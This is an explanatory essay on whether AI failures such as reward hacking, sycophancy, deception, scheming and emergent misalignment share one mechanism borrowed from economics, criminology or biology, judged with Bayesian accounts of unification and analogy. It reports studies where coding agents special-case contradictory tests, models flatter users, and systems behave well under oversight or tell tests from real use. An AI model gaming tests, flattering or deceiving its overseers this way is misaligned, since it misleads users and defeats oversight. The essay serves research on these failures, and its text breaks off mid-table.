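# Judging claims that AI safety failures share one mechanism borrowed from another field

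## What it means to say that many AI failures have one cause

In AI safety research, a unifying framing is a claim that several different AI failures come from one mechanism already known in another field. That field is called the source field, and the failures the mechanism is meant to explain are called the target. Researchers have borrowed mechanisms from economics, medicine, evolutionary biology, statistics, criminology and social psychology. The failures range from chatbots that flatter their users to teams of software agents that build something dangerous that an agent working alone would have fixed.

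In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, for example, Wang and Huang (2026) apply a result from economics to AI training. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only part of a job, the employee shifts effort from what is hard to measure to what is easy. Wang and Huang treat the AI system as the employee, and they say the result gives a single explanation for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), length gaming (padding answers because longer ones score better) and specification gaming (meeting the letter of a task and missing its point).

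The mathematics is short. Suppose an answer has several qualities, each worth wᵢ to the developer, and training rewards only some of them, with weights rᵢ. Wang and Huang assume that the system divides a fixed budget of effort as if each quality had this effective weight:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if training measures the quality
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward, rather than the developer's real aim, drives behaviour. The paper's distortion index is the effective weight divided by the true worth wᵢ. Unmeasured qualities always have the lowest index, so if effort has diminishing returns, they never get more effort than the developer would want, and usually get less.

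Suppose accuracy, pleasantness and candour about doubt are each worth 1, but training rewards them at 1.2, 3 and 0. If λ is 0.5, their effective weights are 1.1, 2 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, their shares of effort move from a third each to about 22, 73 and 5 percent, and the model becomes sycophantic. This example contradicts Wang and Huang's claim that a measured quality gets too much effort whenever its index exceeds 1, because accuracy has an index of 1.1 but loses a third of its effort. Only the quality with the highest index is sure to gain. Wang and Huang's account of sycophancy still holds if training over-rewards pleasantness more than any other quality.

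When developers find a bad habit and patch the reward, a new one appears, a cycle that Wang and Huang compare to whack-a-mole. Their explanation is appealing because, if they are right, these habits are all cases of one problem, and thirty-five years of economic theory already applies to it. It also suggests a practical response. Developers can list the qualities that matter, estimate what each is worth, work out how much weight the reward gives each, and add monitoring where the two differ most.

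### The failures in question

Reward hacking occurs when a system raises the score people use to train or test it without doing what they wanted the score to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy for the reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave coding agents small tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. In one task, a palindrome checker had to ignore punctuation, but one test required it to reject a famous palindrome containing commas and a colon. An agent that writes a special exception for that phrase passes every test by hacking the reward. Even this one label covers several kinds of failure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a learned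 reward, exploiting visible tests, tampering with the environment in which the tests run, and neglecting whatever nobody measures, and warns against combining them into one rate.

Sycophancy is flattering users or agreeing with them excessively, even when they are wrong. Deception is behaviour that serves a system's objective by giving people a false belief. Scheming is strategic deception in which a system behaves well under oversight so that it can later pursue a goal its overseers would reject. Neither deception nor scheming, as defined here, requires conscious intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes growing experimental evidence of deceptive capabilities, including the ability of some models to tell a test from real use.

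Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow training. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) induced it by training models on data such as risky financial advice. The models then showed harmful tendencies well outside what they had been trained on.

A group failure is a bad outcome from a team of agents that would each behave acceptably alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Programs written by teams of one manager and eight coders missed more of the sick patients than a single agent's programs did.

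### Four strengths of claim

The claim "these failures are all really X" can mean at least four things, which require very different evidence. Suppose, for example, that a researcher applies a lesson from forestry to AI. Foresters know that if rangers put out every small fire, dead wood piles up, and the fire that finally escapes is huge. The researcher argues that when developers train away every small misstep, something also accumulates, and the eventual failure is large.

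In its weakest form, the claim is an illustration. A researcher compares a heavily corrected model to an overprotected forest, and a listener who knows about forests understands her worry at once. She needs no evidence about AI for this, only some reason to think that the comparison helps people understand her.

She claims more if she writes down an equation. In it, the stock of fuel grows by a fixed amount each year and shrinks whenever a small fire burns, and the size of the next big fire is proportional to the stock. She is now claiming that fires and AI failures share a mathematical form. To support that, she needs records from lightly and heavily corrected models showing that fewer small failures go with larger big ones, at roughly the rate the equation gives. If she gets them, she has a model template, a mathematical structure with a thin interpretation that scientists reuse across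 fields. The same equation also describes a bathtub that someone empties now and then, so sharing it doesn't show that fires and AI failures share a mechanism.

Some framings deliberately claim only a shared form. Wang and Huang say that a system need only behave as if it maximised their formula, and that the model should be judged by its predictions, not by its fidelity to what happens inside the system. The position of John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, is harder to classify. They ask whether failures of this kind are only superficially alike, and their table of cases ranges from monetary policy and school tests to mate choice and AI. Their opening case is colonial Hanoi, where officials paid a bounty for rat tails and residents began to breed rats. They write that the physical mechanisms vary but a structure recurs: a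 regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents on an imperfect proxy, and this creates pressure that makes the proxy and the goal diverge. They call this a unifying mechanism, but whether it is one depends on how coarsely one may describe the parts. The account directs a developer's attention to the reward but doesn't indicate what to change inside a language model.

A mechanism consists of the parts of a system and how they interact to produce an outcome, so changing a part changes the outcome. In a forest, putting out small fires lets dead wood build up, which fuels larger fires. To show that AI failures share this mechanism, a researcher has to identify what accumulates in the model, show that correction makes it accumulate, and show that removing it shrinks the large failures while everything else stays the same.

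Experiments of roughly this kind on sycophancy found evidence against a single mechanism. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between answers that showed a behaviour and answers that did not. They then added this difference, called a direction, to the model's activity while it was answering. Adding the direction for agreement with false claims increased such agreement but barely changed praise or agreement with true claims. Praise had a separate direction. However, two behaviours that use separate mechanisms in a finished model can still come from the same flaw in training, such as raters who like being pleased. A claim that failures share a mechanism therefore has to specify whether they share it in the finished model or in the training that produced it.

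Srinivasan and colleagues found more support for a borrowed mechanism, diffusion of responsibility, which is the idea from social psychology that people in a group each leave a problem to someone else. On the sepsis task, a single agent's program caught about 24 percentage points more of the sick patients than a team's. Three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of that gap: whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. On a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one of five models. Even the 84 percent figure deserves some caution, because the study did not assign the behaviours at random and the AI annotator that coded the transcripts knew how each run had turned out. An intervention provides better evidence. Putting one agent in charge of safety raised the sepsis score by about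 26 points, though the effect was uneven across models.

The most ambitious claim is that one mechanism explains all the failures on the list. Our forester would have to find the same fuel behind flattery, test-gaming, scheming, emergent misalignment and negligent teams, and show that it accounts for most of each. Showing that one failure leads to another would not establish that they share a cause. For example, *AI Deception* (2025) describes how deception can emerge as a way of exploiting flawed objectives, which would make one failure a source of another.

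One easy check is to apply a single treatment to several failures and see whether they increase or decrease together. Africa and Mani did this with models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. They used consistency training, which pushes a model to respond similarly to related versions of a question. The form of this training that matched the models' internal activity cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points and emergent misalignment by 17, but raised sycophancy by 19.

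This does not refute a common cause, since one cause can work through channels that respond differently to the same treatment. But anyone who asserts a common cause now needs to explain why the effects go in opposite directions. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency suppresses brittle behaviours and entrenches coherent ones, and flattery is very coherent. The split may also be narrower than it looks, because across the consistency methods, the rise in sycophancy was large in base Llama models and close to zero in versions that were already instruction-tuned.

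### Pursuing, believing and acting

People who argue about a framing are often answering different questions, so they can all be right. One may think the framing is worth a year's work, another may doubt that it is true, and a third may want to know whether a regulator should rely on it.

Ozer and Nti, who apply criminology to reward hacking, are unusually explicit that they borrow its theories as sources of hypotheses, "not as claims that machines are offenders". They predicted that pressure would make coding agents cheat more and that a note about a human auditor would make them cheat less, but neither effect survived correction for multiple testing. A framing can still help researchers decide where to look when its predictions fail. In a later exploratory run, adding one sentence stating that the specification takes priority over the tests eliminated cheating across all 280 episodes.

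Other papers make different kinds of claims. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) recommends evolution as a productive way to model alignment, which is mostly a claim about usefulness. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) asks readers to believe that safety training itself systematically generates collective disorders in groups of models.

Deciding how to act depends on how harmful a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the risk of all safeguards failing can depend heavily on whether they fail together. If ten safeguards each fail a tenth of the time, independently, they all fail together once in ten billion. If they always fail in the same conditions, the figure is one in ten, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. If a regulator sees a 5 percent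 chance that the safeguards always fail together and a 95 percent chance that they fail independently, the risk of joint failure is about one in 200, nearly all of it from the scenario the regulator considers improbable. Shared failure of safeguards is not the same as a shared cause of AI misbehaviour, but a single cause that every safeguard misses is one way they could all fail together.

So a framing that is probably false can still justify caution, but it would be a poor reason to drop nine of ten safeguards and perfect the one that remains. Even a framing that is probably true might not justify that.

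### The trouble with a flexible framing

These claims are hard to judge mainly because a flexible framing can fit almost any failure after the event. If a heavily corrected model fails badly, someone using the forest analogy can say that fuel had built up. If it never does, they can say that no spark has reached the fuel yet. If a lightly corrected model fails badly, they can say that the year was dry. Each explanation sounds plausible, but no result could have counted against the idea.

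Published framings are more careful than that, but some are similarly loose. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose that training compresses rich human aims into a simple score and then pushes models to exploit what the score misses. They define the proxy gap as the true value of an output minus its score, and treat long-windedness, sycophancy, unfaithful reasoning and tampering with the evaluator as strategies for exploiting it. Any failure that training rewarded involves such a gap, because a failure is an output of low true value. The clearest exception is goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns the wrong goal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates this from reward hacking because it can happen under a correct specification. Wang and colleagues, however, list it among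 the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking.

Their hypothesis also makes a firmer claim, that the gap should widen as optimisation gets stronger, and they cite experiments in which it did. Those experiments support the part about optimisation, but they are much weaker evidence that fabricated reasoning and flattery are the same thing.

Wang and Huang face a related problem because the analyst decides how many qualities an answer has. They reply that their result holds for any number of qualities, as long as evaluation doesn't cover them all. That is true, but it also means that an analyst who finds a surprising failure can always add the missing quality to the list and report that nobody was measuring it.

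Rival framings can also explain the same facts. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the economics of delegation to groups of agents and attributes their problems to hidden action, meaning that the supervisor cannot see what the other agents do. Diffusion of responsibility could explain most of the same problems. The two framings differ on whether review should help. If hidden action were the cause, reviewing each agent's work should reduce the problems. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several kinds of review, some with explicit safety instructions, and none reliably closed the gap. An economist could answer that the reviewers are agents too and also shirk. That may be correct, but repairs of this kind can protect a framing from any evidence against it.

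The way to avoid this problem is to commit to a result in advance. Wang and Huang predict that giving the same base model more tools will make its work worse on the qualities that nobody evaluates. They leave the experiment to future work.

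## When explaining many findings at once counts as evidence

Until someone runs that experiment, the main argument for Wang and Huang's framing, as for most others, is that it explains many failures at once. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this is evidence that a hypothesis is true. William Whewell, writing in the 1840s, thought it was the best evidence. He called it a "consilience of inductions" when a hypothesis built to explain one class of facts turns out to explain a very different class, and he argued that "no accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence."

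Whewell's best-known example was Newton's law of gravitation. Wayne Myrvold's *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* describes two of the facts behind it. Planets farther from the sun take longer to orbit it, in a fixed mathematical proportion, and the farthest point of each orbit stays almost still from one circuit to the next. If the sun pulls on all the planets by a single power law, either fact shows that the pull weakens with the square of the distance. The two facts seem unrelated without this hypothesis, but an astronomer who accepted it could have predicted either one from the other.

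### Myrvold's decomposition

In *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, Myrvold (2016) distinguishes two ways a hypothesis can unify findings. In mutual information unification, the hypothesis makes one finding informative about another that would otherwise seem unrelated. In common origin unification, the hypothesis traces the findings to one source. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. Myrvold argues that only mutual information unification adds to the evidence for a hypothesis.

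His argument is Bayesian, which means that it treats degrees of belief as probabilities. New evidence multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the Bayes factor, the number of times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The mutual information of two findings A and B is

- I(A, B) = log₂ [P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))]

This is zero if learning A tells you nothing about B, and positive if A makes B more likely. If W is the weight of evidence, meaning the logarithm of the Bayes factor, then for a hypothesis H

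- W(A and B) = W(A) + W(B) + I(A, B if H is true) − I(A, B if H is false)

The support that two findings together give H is the sum of the support each gives alone, plus a term for how much more informative they are about each other if H is true than if it is false. This formula follows from the rules of probability and has no term for a common origin.

Myrvold illustrates this with coins. Suppose you receive two reports of ten coin flips, and both read HHHTTHTHHT. Either someone flipped one fair coin ten times and reported the results twice, or two fair coins were each flipped ten times. Under both hypotheses, each report had a 1 in 1,024 chance of reading that way, so neither report alone favours either hypothesis. But if there was one coin, the second report had to match the first, whereas with two coins the chance of a match was 1 in 1,024. The Bayes factor in favour of one coin is therefore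 1,024, or ten bits, all of it from mutual information.

You could also suppose that there were two coins whose results happened to match. This makes the second report as predictable as the one-coin hypothesis does, so it gets the same boost of 1,024. But before you saw the reports, it was 1,024 times less probable than the plain two-coin hypothesis, and the boost only cancels that out. Anyone can make a hypothesis fit by adding that the facts turned out as they did, but the addition lowers its starting probability.

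Real cases have the same structure. Mars goes round the sky in 1.88 years, and every 2.14 years it temporarily appears to reverse direction. If the planets circle the sun, Mars seems to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it, and you can calculate the second number from the first: 1 / (1 − 1/1.88) = 2.14. In a basic earth-centred system, the two numbers can be set independently. Ptolemy's system linked them with a rule that tied each planet's motion to the sun's, but nothing else in the system gave a reason to expect that rule. Myrvold also mentions the physicist Jean Perrin, who listed 13 distinct phenomena that, if atoms exist, can each be used to calculate Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard quantity of a substance. If matter were continuous, the agreement between the 13 results would be an accident.

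In these examples, the hypothesis leaves a number unspecified, one finding supplies it, and the other finding has to agree with it. A hypothesis that already specifies every detail makes both findings certain, so neither can make the other more likely, and the mutual information given the hypothesis is zero. Its support then comes from the terms for the separate findings. A researcher still gains nothing by adjusting a loose framing until it implies every known failure, because the adjusted version is one of many she could have written and has a correspondingly lower prior probability.

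### Two failures in one model

Suppose an auditor is about to examine a new AI model for flattery and for gaming its tests. One framing attributes both failures to a single mechanism, and the auditor gives this framing a 10 percent chance of being true. She thinks each failure has a 50 percent chance of appearing whether or not the framing is true. If the framing is false, she expects the failures to be independent, so the chance of finding both is 25 percent. If it is true, she puts that chance at 40 percent.

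| What the auditor finds | Probability if the framing is true | Probability if it is false | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both failures | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Flattery only | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Test-gaming only | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.6 |

If she finds both failures, the Bayes factor is 1.6, or 0.68 bits, and her confidence in the framing rises from 10 percent to about 15. This increase comes entirely from mutual information, since neither failure alone is evidence for the framing. If she finds only one, her confidence falls to about 4 percent.

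If the framing only redescribes the failures, for instance by calling both proxy gaps, accepting it gives no extra reason to expect them together. The chance of finding both is 0.25 either way, so the Bayes factor is 1 and a prior probability of 10 percent doesn't change. As with the bathtub and the forest, shared mathematics doesn't guarantee more than a shared description. Colombo and Hartmann make a related point about mathematical frameworks in psychology in *Bayesian Cognitive Science, Unification, and Explanation*.

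Even the rise to 15 percent assumes a powerful mechanism. Suppose half of all models have the underlying flaw and it affects both failures equally. The chance of finding both failures reaches 0.4 only if the flaw raises the probability of each from about 11 percent to about 89 percent. If it raises them from 30 percent to 70 percent, which would still be a large effect, the chance of finding both is only 0.29. The Bayes factor is then 1.16, and the auditor's confidence rises to 11 percent.

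The auditor also has to consider why the failures might occur together even if the framing is false, and one possible reason is model size. Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation of twelve leading models in which sycophancy broke down into several smaller biases, each of which grew with the model's capacity. If bigger models are also better at gaming tests, the two failures will tend to appear together whatever causes them. If this raises the chance of finding both when the framing is false from 0.25 to 0.35, the Bayes factor falls from 1.6 to 1.14. A rival framing that predicts the same pairing also lowers the Bayes factor.

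Experiments can show directly whether one failure makes another more likely, and the results so far are mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, to hack rewards. Both became more deceptive on three evaluations, except that o3-mini did not invent more facts. Yet both scored 0 percent on the study's main test of misalignment. That test may have been too coarse to detect a small change, because its questions did produce stronger internal activity in GPT-4o of a kind the researchers associate with a toxic persona. In these models, then, reward hacking predicted deception, but there is little sign that it predicted the broader misbehaviour that some framings group with it.

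The auditor made her estimates before she looked, but most framings appeared after their failures were well known, and a fact that is already known can't become more probable. Myrvold's answer is to imagine background knowledge that excludes the findings and ask what it would have been reasonable to expect. This is fairly easy for planetary periods. It is harder to say how strongly someone who had never seen a chatbot flatter a user would have expected flattery and test-gaming to go together, and a researcher who likes a framing can easily choose probabilities that favor it. Recording the probabilities before the data exist prevents researchers from adjusting them to fit the findings.

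### Counting the same evidence twice

Testing one model provides little evidence, so a researcher might test twenty. Suppose the two failures are either both present or both absent in sixteen of them. Multiplying the Bayes factors from the table gives about 47, which would raise a 10 percent prior to 84 percent. But suppose the twenty models come from five base models, with four lightly modified copies of each, and the copies of each base model always behave alike. Then the researcher has only five observations, four that match and one that doesn't. The Bayes factor is 2.6, which raises the framing's probability from 10 percent to only 23 percent.

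Real models are only partly independent of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard's data, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures. Testing only the best model from each large laboratory is therefore a poor way to get independent observations.

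*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Three forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw. The study's suggested explanations are still relevant. Overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures are all common causes, but none is a mechanism from another field. If they explain why a failure recurs across laboratories, the recurrence is not evidence for natural selection or diffusion of responsibility.

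A pattern across models can also come from the way researchers test them. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) examined the idea that models make mistakes because they lack particular pieces of knowledge. If that were so, a model should get questions that need the same piece right or wrong together. Within a single model, Ali found this pattern when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or a set of worked examples, but not when each answer was drawn independently. Across 24 models, Ali found a pattern that general skill did not explain, but it was mostly a preference for certain answer letters. The pattern followed the letter when Ali rotated the options, and it depended on one model, Llama-3.2-1B. After Ali corrected for guessing, the little that remained was at the edge of statistical significance, and Ali traced it to the same model and two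 pairs of near-duplicates.

Literature reviews carry a similar risk, because the same few models appear in so many papers. Wang and colleagues describe a sycophancy benchmark run on versions of ChatGPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which are close relatives of the models in the forecasting study. GPT-4o is also one of the two models that researchers trained to hack rewards. Once you know that a model flatters people, you would expect a second paper to report the same thing whether or not the framing is true, so that paper's Bayes factor is close to 1. A reader who counts it as another factor of 1.6 raises the framing's probability from 15 to 22 percent without new evidence.

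### Does a common origin count for anything more?

Some philosophers think that Myrvold's formula leaves out what makes unification persuasive. Marc Lange objected in 2004 with an example from physics. Einstein proposed that light comes in discrete packets, which explained several puzzling phenomena together. On a rival hypothesis, light does not come in packets but, by coincidence, always behaves as if it did. Both hypotheses make the phenomena equally informative about one another, but Lange held that the evidence supports Einstein's more because only Einstein's explains anything. Myrvold replies that this case is like the coincidence of the two matching coins. The evidence gives both hypotheses the same boost, but the coincidental one ends up far less probable because it started that way.

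Lange (2020) argues in *What Inference to the Best Explanation Is Not* that explanation matters through what people already believe. Physicists who took light packets seriously as an explanation thought the spectrum of hot bodies made Einstein's formula for the photoelectric effect more likely, while those who thought any match would be a fluke did not. In this example, belief in a common explanation has its effect by making one finding informative about another, and Myrvold measures how informative it is.

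Lange also denies that a common explanation is automatically more probable than separate ones. If two students hand in the same paragraph, a teacher suspects a common source because she has learned that such matches usually have one. Someone with different experience could learn to expect separate causes. For AI, the relevant experience is how often failures with the same name have turned out to have the same cause. There is little of it so far, and some of it counts against a shared cause, such as the evidence from Vennemeyer and colleagues against a single mechanism for sycophancy.

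Blanchard (2018), in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification*, accepts Myrvold's formula but argues that a common origin can also affect prior probability. In Blanchard's example, a patient has inflammation around the lungs and a rash across the cheeks. Lupus would explain both, and so would flu together with Bloom's syndrome, a separate disease that causes the rash. Suppose each disease explains its symptoms equally well. Given either diagnosis, one symptom gives no further information about the other, so mutual information doesn't favour lupus. But if each disease affects one person in a thousand, lupus has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, while the other two together have 1 in a million. Lupus has the advantage because it requires only one improbable thing to be true, which Blanchard calls explanatory coherence.

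Myrvold discusses a similar case and points out that the advantage depends on how common each disease is. If the single disease affects one person in 100,000 and each of the other two affects one in 100, then ten times as many people have both of the others as have the single disease, and the doctor should favour two diseases. Blanchard would agree, since he claims only that unification helps when other things are equal. They accept the same arithmetic and differ mainly over whether to call the result a virtue of unification.

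Whether one shared mechanism is more probable than several separate causes of AI failures depends on how common those causes are. If five failures have five separate causes, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance of existing, the probability that all five exist is 1 in 100,000, and a single mechanism with a prior of 1 in 10 is far more probable. But flaws in AI training are common. Human raters often prefer agreeable answers, and test suites are usually incomplete. If each cause instead has a 90 percent chance of existing, the probability that all five exist is 59 percent, about six times the prior of the single mechanism. Someone who favors one cause because it is simpler than five therefore needs to show that the five are unlikely to all exist.

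### When a unified theory is a surprise

In a third reply, *Unification and Surprise*, Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid argue that Myrvold overlooks one piece of evidence, that researchers found a unified theory at all. Many collections of facts have no such theory. If experts had good reason to doubt that one could fit the data, finding one is surprising and suggests that the world really is unified in that respect.

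They call a theory viable if it agrees with all the data that anyone could collect in its domain. Let u be the prior probability that the viable theory is a unified one. Let s be the probability that some unified theory would fit the existing data even if the viable theory were not unified. Once researchers have found a unified theory, the probability that the viable theory is unified becomes

- u / (u + (1 − u) × s)

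In the paper's example, the probability that some unified theory is viable starts at u = 2/11, or 18 percent. If a unified theory was bound to turn up anyway, s is 1 and the probability stays at 18 percent. If s is 0.1, it rises to 69 percent. The theory that researchers have found might still be the wrong one, and a small allowance for a second unified theory that fits as well lowers the probability of the one they found to 66 percent.

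The weak point is that s is usually a guess. Castellani and colleagues give one case in which physicists can calculate it. Grand unified theories treat three of the forces of particle physics as one, and only about 3 percent of plausible lists of particles would fit such a theory. The actual list fits, which raises the probability that the forces are unified from a prior of 3 percent to 49 percent.

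The same formula is meant to exclude conspiracy theories, which also trace many facts to a common origin. Conspiracy theorists are often sincerely amazed at how much their theory explains, but their amazement isn't evidence, because it comes from not realising how easy such theories are to build. The explanations are so flexible that a determined person could connect almost any set of events. If a document contradicts the plot, the theorist can say the plotters forged it, and if a witness denies the plot, that they paid her. So s is close to 1, and the theory gains no support from explaining many facts.

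Respectable research can have the same problem. Castellani and colleagues discuss the spread of the Indo-European languages, which some scholars tied to farmers expanding from Anatolia and others to the first horse riders of the Eurasian steppe. Each account joined two large events in a single story, and recent genetic work has made both accounts more doubtful. According to the paper, scholars could have been wary from the start, because the evidence was loose enough that someone was likely to find a unified story, and the fact that they found two might have been a warning.

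Castellani and colleagues set three conditions for treating a theory's ability to explain many findings as evidence for it. Scientists must have data from distinct domains, they must not expect a unified theory to exist, and they must find one. AI framings have trouble meeting the first condition because flattery and test-gaming often come from the same training of the same models. John and colleagues' framing meets it better because it also covers rat bounties and mate choice.

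It is harder to show that a unified theory would be unexpected. Researchers have borrowed framings for AI failures from at least six fields within a few years, which suggests that such framings are easy to construct. If s, the chance of finding one when the failures share no mechanism, is 0.9, then finding one raises a 10 percent prior only to 11 percent. If s were 0.1, it would raise the prior to 53 percent. Having several framings also makes it harder to believe any particular one. Even someone certain that AI failures have a single cause would give each of six equally good framings only about a one in six chance.

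A defender could fairly reply that most of these framings hardly fit the data, because they are too loose to conflict with it. If a framing has to connect measurable quantities, few qualify, and a successful one would be surprising. It would also have the mutual information that Myrvold requires.

Wang and Huang's model could be put to such a test, because λ, the degree to which the reward drives behaviour, affects how much effort every quality gets. In the earlier example, the rewards for accuracy, pleasantness and candour were 1.2, 3 and 0. Nobody can observe an AI model's effort directly, so a researcher would need a reasonable stand-in for it. Suppose she finds that candour gets about a fifth as much effort as accuracy. That gives a λ of 0.5, which implies that pleasantness gets about 3.3 times as much effort as accuracy. If she measures roughly that ratio, lost candour and flattery are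 two agreeing measurements of λ, just as Perrin's 13 phenomena gave agreeing measurements of one number. If pleasantness gets only 1.2 times as much effort as accuracy, flattery gives a λ of about 0.05, and no single value can explain both findings.

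## When a mechanism from another field carries over

Even if both findings gave the same λ, an AI model might fall short on candour for a different reason than an employee neglects unmeasured work. In Holmström and Milgrom's theory, the employee has limited time and attention, so effort spent on one task leaves less for the others. It isn't obvious that training has an equivalent. A single answer has limited room, but a round of training might make answers both more accurate and more pleasant. Whether the economics carries over depends on whether something in an AI system is limited in the way the employee's attention is, and a good fit to the formula doesn't show that.

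### How an argument by analogy works

In an argument by analogy, someone notes that a familiar source and a less familiar target share some features, and concludes that they probably share another. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse divided the features of a source into three groups. One of her examples compares the particles of a gas to billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the features physicists know the balls and the particles share, such as motion and impact. The negative analogy consists of those they know the particles lack, such as colour. The neutral analogy consists of those they haven't yet checked, which make the comparison useful because they suggest what to look for next.

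An analogy can list many shared features and still give no support to its conclusion. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets probably have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they circle the sun and take their light from it, and some have moons. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Paul Bartha requires a clear causal or logical link, within the source case, between the shared features and the feature the arguer wants to carry over. Reid would therefore have to explain how the features he lists contribute to life on Earth. The arguer also needs some reason to think the same link could hold in the target case, and the argument fails if the two cases are known to differ in anything essential to that link.

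Only some differences between two fields affect whether a mechanism carries over. An AI model has no salary, but that is no objection to Wang and Huang's theory, because the reward in training has the same role there. The lack of a fixed budget of effort would be a more serious objection, because that budget is the reason a gain in one quality reduces another.

In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), John Norton argues that facts about the particular subject, not a general rule, make an analogy sound. In 1610, Galileo saw bright points in the dark part of the moon grow and merge as the sun rose there, and he concluded that they were mountaintops. The inference was good because sunlight travels in straight lines and opaque objects block it, on the moon as on Earth. Galileo could also use that fact to estimate the height of the mountains.

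Bartha and Norton would treat an untested framing differently. Bartha holds that an analogy that meets his conditions makes a hypothesis plausible enough to investigate, while Norton holds that an analogy supports its conclusion only as far as there are grounds for the fact it rests on. A researcher can accept both points if she distinguishes reasons to investigate an idea from reasons to believe it.

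### What shared equations leave open

Many borrowed mechanisms arrive as mathematics. A famous case is the pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra each found in the 1920s for a population of prey, x, and of predators, y:

- dx/dt = ax − bxy
- dy/dt = −cy + dxy

Prey multiply at rate a unless predators eat them, and predators die off at rate c unless they eat. The two meet at a rate proportional to the number of prey, x, times the number of predators, y. The populations therefore cycle, with predators increasing after their prey do and then eating so many that both decline.

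As Herfeld notes in *Model Transfer in Science*, researchers have also used this model to study the growth of cancer cells and the business cycle. In Richard Goodwin's economic version, employment replaces the prey and workers' share of national income replaces the predators. When employment is high, workers can bargain for higher wages. Higher wages cut into profits, so firms invest less and employment falls. The same equations describe the economy and the sea, but the processes behind them are different. Volterra wanted to explain why predatory fish had become more common in the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was less fishing. His answer involves something fishermen can change, which is how much they fish. An economist using the same equations still has to find out what, if anything, affects an economy the way fishing affects the sea.

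Humphreys (2019), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, argues that moving a piece of mathematics to a new field is justified by its construction assumptions, the ones from which scientists derived it. If those assumptions hold in the new field, the researcher doesn't need to appeal to resemblance. If she has only a good fit, she knows little about the process behind it, because different processes can produce the same pattern, as with the power laws of scale-free networks.

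Other philosophers think templates carry more meaning than this. Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers hold that scientists adopt a template partly for the concepts that come with it. Wybo Houkes and Sjoerd Zwart studied the use of the Lotka-Volterra equations to model the spread of new technologies. They found that the equations could not be separated from a thin interpretation, such as a generic account of the process. This narrows the range of systems the equations suit, but a generic account of competition still doesn't specify what competes in a particular system or how.

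A model's popularity is weak evidence that its assumptions hold. Herfeld says economists have been more open to imported models that fit their existing commitments, such as the idea of equilibrium. Sebastiaan Tieleman explains model transfer by shared validation criteria, the standards a field uses to decide whether a model is good enough for its purpose. If researchers in two fields check only whether a model reproduces a certain curve, the model can pass from one field to the other without anyone testing how the curve arises.

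Models also change when they move to a new field. Herfeld and Peruzzi (2026), in *Model Transfer as a Case of Interdisciplinary Research in Science*, sketch a taxonomy of the modifications that make them usable there. Evidence for the original model supports the modified one only if that evidence doesn't depend on what the borrower changed.

### *Epistemic Traps*

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies a mechanism from economics to sycophancy, hallucination (stating falsehoods with confidence) and strategic deception. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo studied agents who learn about the world with the wrong set of theories. Such an agent picks the available theory that best fits what it has seen and acts optimally under it. Its actions affect what it sees next, so acting on a mistaken theory can keep producing evidence for that theory. An action is Berk-Nash rationalizable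 if it belongs to a set of actions that are each optimal under some available theory that best fits the data the set produces.

In the model of sycophancy, an AI system repeatedly chooses between a flattering answer and an honest one. Raters approve of flattery with probability s and of honesty with probability h. The system doesn't know these numbers and can't conceive of them as independent. It assumes that if flattery wins approval with probability θ, honesty wins it with probability 1 − θ. If it flatters in a fraction f of its answers, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

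- θ = f × s + (1 − f) × (1 − h)

The system flatters if θ is above one half and is honest if θ is below it. These examples show how it compares with a system that knows both approval rates:

| Approval of flattery | Approval of honesty | System with the wrong model | System with the right model |
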